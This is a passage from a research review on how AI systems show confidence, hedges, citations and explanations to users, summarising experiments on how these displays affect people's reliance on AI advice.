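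Any overstatement of an AI's confidence has to fit the people who will see it. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their overstatement to a model of users' behaviour, whereas Li and colleagues' overconfident AI simply had a higher average confidence. This may be why the first helped users and the second harmed them. A hospital with both new and experienced doctors could not choose one overstatement that suited everybody. Users may also change their habits as they learn how often the AI is wrong. If they discover the overstatement, Li and colleagues' second experiment suggests that they will trust the predictions less.

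A further objection is that people use probabilities for more than deciding whether to agree. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give the standard rule for when a security analyst should investigate an alert:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should investigate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being real. If a hospital used the same rule for suspected pneumonia, a patient with a 12% chance of having it should get further tests. But the prospect-theory correction would show that chance as about 6%, so a doctor who applied the rule to the displayed number would send the patient home.

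The doctor also has a right to expect a stated probability of 80% to be calibrated. The system could instead leave the figure calibrated and state the recommended action beside it, such as "further tests advised above 9%", without deceiving anyone. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a display of this kind for security alerts, but they tested it only in a simulation with no human users.

### The user's own confidence

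An overconfident doctor might dismiss an AI that is 80% confident, while an underconfident one might defer to an AI that is only 60% confident. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found in an income-prediction experiment that people relied on the AI less appropriately when their confidence did not match their accuracy.

They then tried three ways to improve people's judgement of themselves: asking them to think of reasons why the opposite answer might be right, asking them to treat each answer as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. Thinking of the opposite and getting feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, though people found thinking of the opposite more demanding and liked it less. In a further experiment with an AI adviser, calibrating people's self-confidence reduced underreliance and improved performance.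 It did not reduce overreliance, perhaps because people who learn they are often wrong have more reason to defer to the AI, even when it is wrong.

Even a user with perfect self-knowledge can have trouble using a calibrated confidence figure, because calibration holds only on average across all the cases that receive that figure. Suppose the X-ray system reports pneumonia with 80% confidence on 100 films and with 70% confidence on another 100. The doctor has examined all the patients and doubts the diagnosis in 40 of each 100.

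| | Correct when the doctor agrees (of 60) | Correct when the doctor doubts it (of 40) | Correct overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System confidence 80% | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| System confidence 70% | 44 | 26 | 70 |

The system is perfectly calibrated across these films. Yet when the doctor doubts the diagnosis, the system is right in 55% of cases at 80% confidence and in 65% of cases at 70%. A doctor in doubt should therefore trust the report less at 80% than at 70%, but the display doesn't show this. Confidence figures are easy to use only if, among cases where the user is equally sure, outputs with higher figures are correct more often. Developers can test for this by recording users' own confidence before the advice appears, and can recalibrate the system separately for cases that users find doubtful.

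The usefulness of a conformal prediction set, which lists every diagnosis the system can't rule out, depends even more on what the user knows. Suppose a system gives a single diagnosis for 60 of 100 films and is right on 55, and gives two diagnoses for each of the other 40, including the right one for 35. If the system chose the likelier diagnosis from each pair and was right on 22, it would get 77 films right in total. A doctor who used the patients' symptoms to choose and was right on 28 would get 83. But the right diagnosis is missing from ten of the sets, and a doctor who never looks beyond the list will be wrong on all ten, including any they would have diagnosed correctly without it.

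### Numbers, words, frequencies and graphics

Percentages are precise and let users apply a threshold, but only if users know what the percentage is of. Counts make this clearer. "95 of every 590 alarms are real" already accounts for how rare threats are, whereas a 95% hit rate leaves users to work that out. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reasoned more accurately with such counts, known as natural frequencies, than with probabilities. Their own experiment used only probabilities, so it does not show whether users would have done better with counts than with hit rates.

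Words and colours suit people who have no time to read a number. An operator can tell at a glance whether an alarm is marked "warning" or "caution". But such labels hide differences within a level, and two users may understand "caution" differently unless the designer says how often each label is right.

The form and placement of a graphic can also affect how well people use it. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson on a system that helped soldiers tell friend from foe. The experiment showed the system's confidence as either a pie chart or a random mesh, a pattern whose texture conveys the probability, and placed it either with the system's identification or apart from it. People relied on the system more appropriately when they saw the mesh and when the confidence appeared with the identification. Keeping the two together makes it harder to read one without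 the other. But in a sonar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, which Du and colleagues also describe, rings that showed the likelihood of a target did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

Abstract symbols such as bars may also hide where the uncertainty comes from. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* describes a display that coloured the objects in the driver's view according to how the car had classified them. This improved drivers' awareness of the situation without changing their trust or mental load. A driver who can see that the car has misclassified a cyclist as a signpost knows to watch the cyclist, whereas a falling bar would not show which object was the problem.

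Designers can show a quantity as a range instead of a single estimate. *Missing Pieces* (2024) reports a field study in which gig drivers used a tool that estimated their earnings. The researchers expected more detailed estimates to raise trust and reliance, and ranges to lower them, but the results only partly supported these predictions. Drivers relied on the tool more if they felt they earned at least as much as it estimated, even at the same level of trust. In daily use, people may judge a tool by whether results fall short of its estimates, and a range gives them a fairer idea of what to expect.

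### When a display helps and how to notice that it is failing

Confidence displays worked best for pilots and drivers, who could respond to low confidence by looking outside or trying a different action. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study, who predicted incomes, had no such options, and their accuracy did not improve. Before adding a confidence figure, a designer should ask what the user can do when it is low. A doctor, for example, can order a blood test or ask a radiologist. If the user can do nothing, the system may need to withhold the answer instead.

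A confidence figure is also more helpful when it varies enough to separate good outputs from bad ones. Nizri and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the confidence of individual predictions had little effect on trust, while the model's stated and observed accuracy had more. They also describe a study by Barbosa and colleagues in which showing class probabilities for ambiguous pictures of animals did not significantly improve trust calibration, and sometimes made people more sceptical. If the figure is around 50% for every hard case, users learn only that the case is hard, which they can usually see for themselves.

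Developers can check whether a confidence display is working by recording how often users follow the system at each confidence level. If users follow 85% of outputs at 60% confidence and 86% of those at 95%, they are ignoring the confidence figure. It is a better sign if users follow the system much more often when confidence is high than when it is low, but only if final accuracy improves too.

Records of what users check can reveal other problems. An operator who never opens amber alerts probably no longer believes that amber means anything. Users may also rely on the confidence display instead of checking. Villavicencio and colleagues found that one way of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers led people to click fewer links and search the web less. Drivers in the heartbeat experiment instead spent time watching the display when they could have been watching the road.

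## Expressing uncertainty in language model answers

One number can describe how likely a classifier's output is to be right because the output is a single claim, but a language model usually answers in prose that makes many claims. Suppose a doctor asks a language model how to treat a patient's pneumonia, and the answer makes ten claims about things such as the drug, the dose and the side effects. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole answer has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of being right. A designer could honestly display either figure, but a doctor who sees only "60%" can't tell whether every claim is slightly doubtful or whether nine are 99% likely to be right and the dose only 66%, which also comes to about 60%.

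Prose sounds confident or doubtful even if no one designed it to. Designers therefore have to choose when to express doubt, in whose voice, in which words, and about how small a part of the answer.

### What models know and what readers think they know

If designers leave the wording to the model, readers are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 122 people questions along with a model's answer and its explanation of that answer. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers had calculated from token probabilities. The researchers then looked for two gaps, which can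 be written as:

- Calibration gap = expected calibration error of readers' estimates − that of the model's confidence
- Discrimination gap = AUROC of the model's confidence − AUROC of readers' estimates

In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers described the calibration gap more simply, as a disconnect between what the models know and what people think they know. It appeared with all three models, and so did the discrimination gap. Readers did only a little better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5:

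| AUROC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers' estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination gap | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, though the choice of questions may have exaggerated this. The researchers picked similar numbers of questions at most levels of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and readers had no way of knowing that the set was so hard. The discrimination gap is less open to this objection because it depends on how readers ranked the answers, not on how high their estimates were overall.

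A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. Confidence was low, medium or high ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. Readers believed longer explanations more, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest). Most participants knew little about the subjects, and a specialist might benefit more from a long explanation.

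Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more confident than they are. Companies train models on the preferences of human raters, who tend to favour long, detailed explanations. A model that has already committed to an answer may also write whatever text best fits that answer. Their experiments did not test either idea.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. The researchers set two thresholds, so that low confidence was expressed as "I am not sure", medium as "I am somewhat sure" and high as "I am sure". They tested this rule by reanalysing the second experiment, keeping only the cases in which a participant had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen.

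Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Across the exam-question experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell from the wording that an answer was doubtful, but they did not know enough to find a better one.

### Whose voice expresses the doubt

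A hedge can be personal ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in an experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. One of these groups saw no hedges, one saw personal hedges on a random half of the answers, and one saw impersonal hedges on a random half.

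People who saw personal hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people following fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

Because the hedges were random, they gave no information about which answers were wrong. Half the answers were right, so if people had rejected more right and wrong answers to the same extent, their accuracy would have stayed the same. It rose, which suggests that a personal hedge made people examine the answers more carefully or look elsewhere. The result is weaker evidence that personal hedges work better than impersonal ones, because one effect can be significant and the other not, even when the difference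 between them is small.

Other experiments have not found the same gain in accuracy. The hedges in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues were also personal, but participants were supposed to rely only on their own knowledge and the model's answer, and a warning is more useful to people who can look things up. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also did not improve when Villavicencio and colleagues gave people links and a search tool for similar medical questions. Their experiment, however, expressed uncertainty in numbers and colours.

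Using the first person may also have drawbacks. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger, which found first-person hedges more persuasive than impersonal ones. They also raise the concern that "I" makes a system seem more human and so leads people to trust it too much. Design guidance from Microsoft recommends first-person hedges, including ones with a number, such as "I am 60% confident that…". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with the system's users.

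### Which words to use

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured how often people relied on trivia answers that opened with different phrases. People relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's" and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They relied on 84% of answers that began "I'm pretty confident it's" but only 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", although the two phrases mean nearly the same. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of this difference may be chance.

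A phrase also misleads if the model uses it for a different level of certainty than readers expect. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, mostly from older psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They then instructed models to use such expressions in their answers. For each model, they calculated which probability for each expression would best predict whether the answers containing it were right. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions:

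| Expression | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

These figures imply that a reader should believe GPT-4o slightly more when it writes "I think" than when it writes "almost certain". The individual values are doubtful, though. The calculation used about 300 questions from each set, so rare expressions may have appeared only a few times. The value for "likely" implies that answers containing it were never right, which is hard to believe, and three unrelated expressions received exactly the same value of 0.355. The GPT-4o column also shows how the expressions related to correct answers, not necessarily what the model "meant" by them.

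A separate test gives better evidence of the mismatch. On school mathematics problems, Duan and colleagues used the human values to predict which of GPT-4o's answers were right, and got an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance. With values fitted to the model, the AUROC was about 0.6. On the science questions, values fitted to one model also predicted fairly well which of other models' answers were right, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72.

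A method like that of Yeh and colleagues, which rewords hedges to match a model's observed accuracy, could use the human values to choose phrases. But these values are averages, and people differ widely in how they interpret "very confident", so no wording will suit every reader.

### What people take "confidence" to mean

Readers may also disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This*, interviewed eight regular users of AI tools, aged 16 to 29, and showed them several designs. The interviewees understood confidence in at least four ways:

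- the probability that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is correct
- how closely the answer follows its source
- a sign, when confidence is high, that the system has already checked the answer

Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. For the answer about treating pneumonia, the figure is 60% under the first meaning and 95% under the second, and it could be 100% under the third if the model had accurately copied an outdated guideline. Someone who holds the fourth meaning has no reason to check anything. A display could avoid much of this confusion by stating what its figure counts, for example "about 6 in 10 answers like this are correct in every detail".

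Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common methods.

They then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer, which was either right or wrong. It concerned the care of a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol. There were six versions of the display:

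- no indicator
- a label reading "high" or "low" confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, for example that plant experts agree or that few sources give the same instructions

The indicators had little effect. People who saw a statement of confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. High stated confidence therefore raised belief in an answer about as much as correctness did, and its effect did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. The type of indicator accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in ratings of accuracy, trust and overall impression.

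Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, people trusted the chatbot least when they saw percentages, and slightly but significantly more when they saw labels or source icons. Neither labels nor icons differed significantly from showing no indicator. Participants saw a screenshot and could not open the sources, so any trust the icons added came from their presence alone.

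Sources with a sentence about confidence got the highest rating for giving people enough information to judge the answer, but scored only 0.16 points out of 5 higher than the speech bubble. Interviewees valued sources as proof, but some admitted they would not open them when in a hurry, and one had followed links to websites that did not exist. They liked designs that quoted the relevant passage because these took less effort to check.

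After their first ratings, participants learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust or overall impression, while trust differed by 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong answers. This is unsurprising, since people don't need a confidence figure once they know whether the answer is right. Chatbot users often never find out, so the small effects in the first ratings are more relevant to ordinary use.

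The reveal lowered trust by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 points among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that it may be better for displays to err on the side of caution. But trust probably fell more in the high-confidence group because the display had raised their opinion of the chatbot beforehand. Understating confidence also has a drawback, since it led people to reject correct advice more often in the city-photograph experiment by Li and colleagues.

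Warren and colleagues measured impressions rather than decisions. Participants didn't have to act on the answers by watering a plant or taking a drug, so they had little reason to study the indicator. The experiment is good evidence about first impressions in a large and varied sample, but it can't show whether an indicator would stop someone from acting on a wrong dose.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

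One interviewee suggested highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer instead of giving it a single score. In their experiment with medical questions, Villavicencio and colleagues compared displays at three levels of detail, along with one that showed no uncertainty. Each participant answered eight questions, and the text of the model's answers was the same in every group.

A bar showed the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer as a single percentage. A diagram showed uncertainty at the level of steps, linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. Red shading showed how improbable each word had been when the model wrote it, and readers could adjust how many words the display highlighted.

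| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Wrong AI answers followed | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final answers correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Marking words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The increase was about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so people became more willing to accept what they read but no more selective. Villavicencio and colleagues think that a reader who sees three red words may conclude that the rest of the answer is safe. But a model can assign high probability to a false statement, which then goes unmarked. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, while others called it visual noise.

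The step diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. The estimated chance that someone clicked a link fell from 56% to 32% per question, and the chance of a web search fell from 34% to 25%. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. There is some evidence that they chose well when to search, since they searched for 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who saw no expression of uncertainty.

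The whole-answer bar and the step diagram both made people less confident in their own answers, which could be useful for people who are overconfident. The bar did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI or checked elsewhere.

The displays differed in their graphics and methods of estimating uncertainty as well as in level of detail, so the results for the word-level display may reflect the weaknesses of token probabilities or of red shading. The researchers chose not to calibrate the estimates because they wanted to test the kind of signals that current systems might provide, and better estimates might have given better results.

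Other experiments suggest that the effect of highlighting depends on what is highlighted. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, in which programmers finished faster when the code they would probably need to edit was highlighted. Those highlights mark likely edits, whereas an improbable word may only be an unusual way to say something true. Spatharioti and colleagues tested highlighting the uncertain parts of a language model's answers in search. Kim and colleagues consider the results of both the code and search studies promising, particularly where the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

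Highlighting can also make people too cautious. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. In another experiment, by Do and colleagues, highlighting text according to its factuality made answers easier to check and increased trust.

### Helping readers decide what to check

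In a long answer, highlights can be so numerous that readers still don't know where to start. Some problems also appear only when sentences are read together. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark whatever they doubted in long AI-written texts. The participants marked single words, sentences, whole passages and statements that seemed to conflict. One asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968.

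Mei and colleagues built a tool, U-Lens, that turns such doubts into a ranked list:

1. It picks out words, sentences and passages that a reader might want to check, and pairs of statements that may conflict.
2. It estimates the probability that the facts support each word, sentence or passage, and ranks it by 1 minus that probability. Possible conflicts get a separate score.
3. For each item, it explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching the web or asking the model to clarify.

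The estimates come from a statistical model that uses signals such as token probabilities. The researchers fitted and tested it on 7,059 pieces of text from 150 answers, which GPT-5.4 had labelled using web searches.

Eighteen people tried both U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could check only five items.

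| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on text without errors (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All these differences were significant except the one in correct judgements. The comparison is demanding because both displays drew their estimates from the same statistical model. But U-Lens also had finer targets, a ranking, explanations and advice, and the experiment can't show which of these helped.

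When people used U-Lens, about 97% of their checks were on real errors, yet they judged only 72.5% of the items correctly. On these figures, someone who marked every checked item wrong would have done better. The tool was good at directing people to errors but less good at helping them recognise them. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that people may know an answer is doubtful without being able to work out whether it is correct.

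Participants kept some independence, following the tool's main suggestion in 43 of 90 checks. Thirteen said it drew their attention to details they would normally have taken for granted, such as a birthplace. But six worried that it fragmented their reading, and one said they would never check a sentence it had not marked. The small number of wasted checks does not show how many errors people missed. A designer could measure that by planting errors in text the tool leaves unmarked and counting how many of those errors readers find.

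### When to express uncertainty

A warning that appears on every answer can't help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the chatbot always recommended consulting a healthcare professional when it gave advice about labetalol, whether the starting dose it gave was the correct 100 mg or a wrong 500 mg.

People most want warnings where mistakes can do serious harm. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident in an answer about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-playing and games. But in the experiment, confidence indicators seemed to have weaker effects on medical questions than on the others. People rated the medical answers as less accurate and trusted them less whichever indicator they saw, perhaps because they were already wary.

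Some users already adjust their trust to the stakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false statements by language models. About 11% described consciously varying their trust with the situation. One respondent said they trusted an answer completely when an error was acceptable, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be right.

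When the stakes are higher, an answer must be more likely to be right before someone can act on it without checking, but the stakes do not change the probability that it is right. The rule for security alerts applies here in a slightly different form. A check that always finds the error is worth making when the probability of error exceeds the effort of checking divided by the harm from an undetected error, with both measured in the same units.

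Suppose checking a claim takes two minutes. If a mistake about watering a plant is as bad as losing 20 minutes, the reader should check when the chance of error is above 10%. If a wrong medication dose is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, the threshold is 0.2%. The system should describe a claim with a 5% chance of error as 95% certain in both answers, but advise the reader to check it only in the medical one.

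## Giving evidence for and against a result

Good evidence makes an answer quicker to check. A doctor who doubts the dose in a language model's answer might need ten minutes to check it in a prescribing guide, but only one if the answer quotes the relevant line and links to the page. A system can also offer similar past cases, or findings that count for or against its result. But people may also be persuaded by evidence they never examine.

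### Checking an answer instead of solving the task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. In its main example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the system draws its path, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall.

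Suppose solving a task takes s minutes, checking an answer takes c minutes, and the system is right with probability p. A user who checks every answer, and solves the task only when the answer fails the check, spends c + (1 − p)s minutes on average. Checking therefore saves time over solving every task unaided if c is less than ps. For example, if the system is right 70% of the time and the task takes ten minutes, a reliable check saves time if it takes less than seven minutes.

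Even a poor AI system can improve a person's accuracy if the person can reliably check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is right 50% of the time without the AI could accept its answers that pass the check, classify the remaining images themselves, and be right 55% of the time.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations in five of them, including mazes and trivia questions, let people verify the AI's answer. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The explanations for the other 24 tasks did not allow verification, and in 21 of these, people working with the AI did not do better than both people alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and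 confidence. The pattern fits the argument, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

Highlighting text can let a user verify an answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can be enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to condemn the film. An explanation can also expose a mistake in how a system reached its result without saving the user any work. If a heat map shows that the X-ray system relied on the hospital's label, the doctor still has to read the whole X-ray, and the system's report may still be correct.

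Some questions require evidence about the alternatives. Suppose a maze has three exits and the user wants the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing a path to the recommended exit would not help much, but drawing the shortest path to each exit would. Similarly, a doctor considering a diagnosis of pneumonia has to compare it with other illnesses.

### How sources affect reliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each and answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation that gave supporting details, and some came with three links to sources.

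| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong AI answers followed | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Final answers correct | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people follow more of Theta's answers, right or wrong, while sources made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so people who saw only the answer followed wrong answers more often than right ones.

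The best design depends on how accurate the system is. If Theta had been right on 90% of the questions and people had followed right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have got 74% right with both an explanation and sources, 72% with only an explanation and 69% with only sources.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who opened none and 19.5% when there were no sources. Part of this difference may be because careful people click more. People who opened a source still answered incorrectly nearly two thirds of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A reader who opens a link still has to find the relevant passage and notice that it contradicts the answer.

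An answer's own explanation sometimes contains evidence against it. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at only about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. This comparison rests on only three questions with contradictory explanations, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

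People look at evidence more when it is close at hand. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could open documents beside the claim and the AI's verdict. About two thirds opened all of them, and almost everyone opened at least one for each claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that people were more confident in their decisions when they used the evidence. However, fact-checkers expect to read documents, and people may check more when researchers are watching. When Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, the source-clicking rate was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

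### Trust in citations that nobody opens

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In the study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each answer. Depending on the group, answers had no citations, one or five. For some people, the cited web pages were ones a search engine had found for the answer, while for others they were taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

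People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one. People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and checking meant only hovering over a number to see the web address.

People who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or they may have become suspicious when they saw an irrelevant address.

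These results differ from those of Kim and colleagues, who found that sources made people more selective, perhaps because Ding and colleagues measured trust rather than decisions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong. When Theta's wrong answers came without an explanation, sources raised confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Sources can therefore improve people's decisions but still make them too sure of their mistakes. In Warren and colleagues' chatbot experiment, by contrast, source icons did not significantly change trust.

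### How often citations support their claims

A citation can fail because the page does not exist, does not support the claim, or is itself wrong. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports how often citations support their claims in the work of deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. On DRBench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks from 2025, the share of citations that did so ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a report with 50 cited claims, 11 would lack support from their citations at the lower rate and three at the higher rate.

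The other test, DRACO, uses 100 tasks based on what people asked the search service Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These scores are marks under a grading scheme, so 65% does not mean a third of the citations were false. Both sets of figures predate the models of late 2026.

Citations in AI-generated reports often look more reliable than they are. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports by 14 language models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages supported the specific claims less reliably. When models searched more, factual accuracy fell while the links looked as good as before. A reader who opens a link and finds a page on the right topic therefore still needs to check whether it supports the claim.

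A model can find the right source and still misreport it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model that can run on a personal device. Giving the model more of the source material raised the share of cited claims backed by their sources from 45% to 58%. The share was still 58% when the researchers supplied the correct sources.

A missing citation can also be informative. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that claims with no support in any page the chatbot had retrieved were less factual than claims with such support. The unsupported claims may have come from the model's memory. But some claims without a citation were supported by pages the chatbot had retrieved but not cited, so a designer could search all the retrieved pages before marking a sentence as unsupported.

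### Similar past cases

An X-ray system could also support its report by showing earlier films that look similar and turned out to show pneumonia. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, compared this kind of explanation with two others. In one experiment, 659 people identified handwritten digits with an AI's help. In the other, 665 people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Each participant saw one of three styles of explanation or none:

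- *Inductive*: similar examples from the class the AI had predicted, from which the user infers what they have in common.
- *Abductive*: highlights on the parts of the image or text that mattered to the AI, from which the user infers the best reason for its answer.
- *Deductive*: stated features and how they lead to the answer, such as the strokes that make a digit a 7.

For digits, similar examples nearly quadrupled the odds that people agreed with the AI, compared with no explanation. When the AI had little uncertainty about its answer, the examples also cut the odds of a correct final answer to about a fifth, mainly because of cases where the AI was wrong. For reviews, the examples significantly raised agreement only when the AI was uncertain, and they did not significantly change accuracy.

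When the AI was uncertain, highlights raised agreement at least as much as similar examples did in both experiments. But when the AI was certain, highlights made people agree less, and the researchers could not explain why. The tasks were easy for people to do alone, so the results may not apply to medical images.

Examples chosen only from the predicted class are one-sided. If the AI mistakes a 4 for a 9, it shows the user 9s that resemble the 4, which look like good evidence for the wrong answer. The X-ray system could instead show the 20 most similar earlier films with their diagnoses, whatever those were. If 15 of those patients had pneumonia and five did not, the doctor could roughly estimate a 75% chance of pneumonia and look at the five exceptions. The diagnoses would have to come from later tests, because the system's own earlier reports might repeat the same error. The examples could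 still mislead if the system matched films by the hospital's label.

### Letting the user choose the hypothesis

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that systems should often stop recommending answers and instead help people test their own. He describes two friends who give advice. Bluster always states an opinion and defends it. Prudence asks what the other person is thinking of doing, then gives evidence for and against it. Miller calls a system that works like Prudence *evaluative AI*.

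In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system highlights three likely ones, and the doctor chooses to look at basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The lesion's colour, its position on the back, its scarring and its occasional bleeding support this diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at melanoma in the same way before deciding.

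Miller mainly argues that recommending an answer encourages people to fixate on it, and that an explanation which only defends the answer makes this worse. He also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who stuck to their first idea did poorly, but those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it, which is the kind of reasoning evaluative AI is meant to support.

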